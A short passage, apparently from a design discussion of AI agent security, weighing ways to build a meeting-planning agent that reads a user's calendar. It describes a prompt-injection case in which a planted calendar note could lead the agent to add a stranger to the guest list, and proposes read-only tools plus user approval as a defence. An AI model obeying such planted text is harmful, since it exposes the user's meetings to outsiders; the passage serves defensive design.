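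Designs that let the planner read Ana's calendar can handle both surprises, but they also expose the planner to the planted note.

A combination could work better for this task. In the first stage, the agent would only read the calendars and the list of rooms, using tools that cannot change anything or send data out. It would then propose a date, a room and a list of people to invite. Once the user approved these, the agent could switch to another free room without asking, but it would have to ask before changing the date or the guests. The planted note could still put the stranger on the proposed list, so the protection would depend on the user reading one short list of names.
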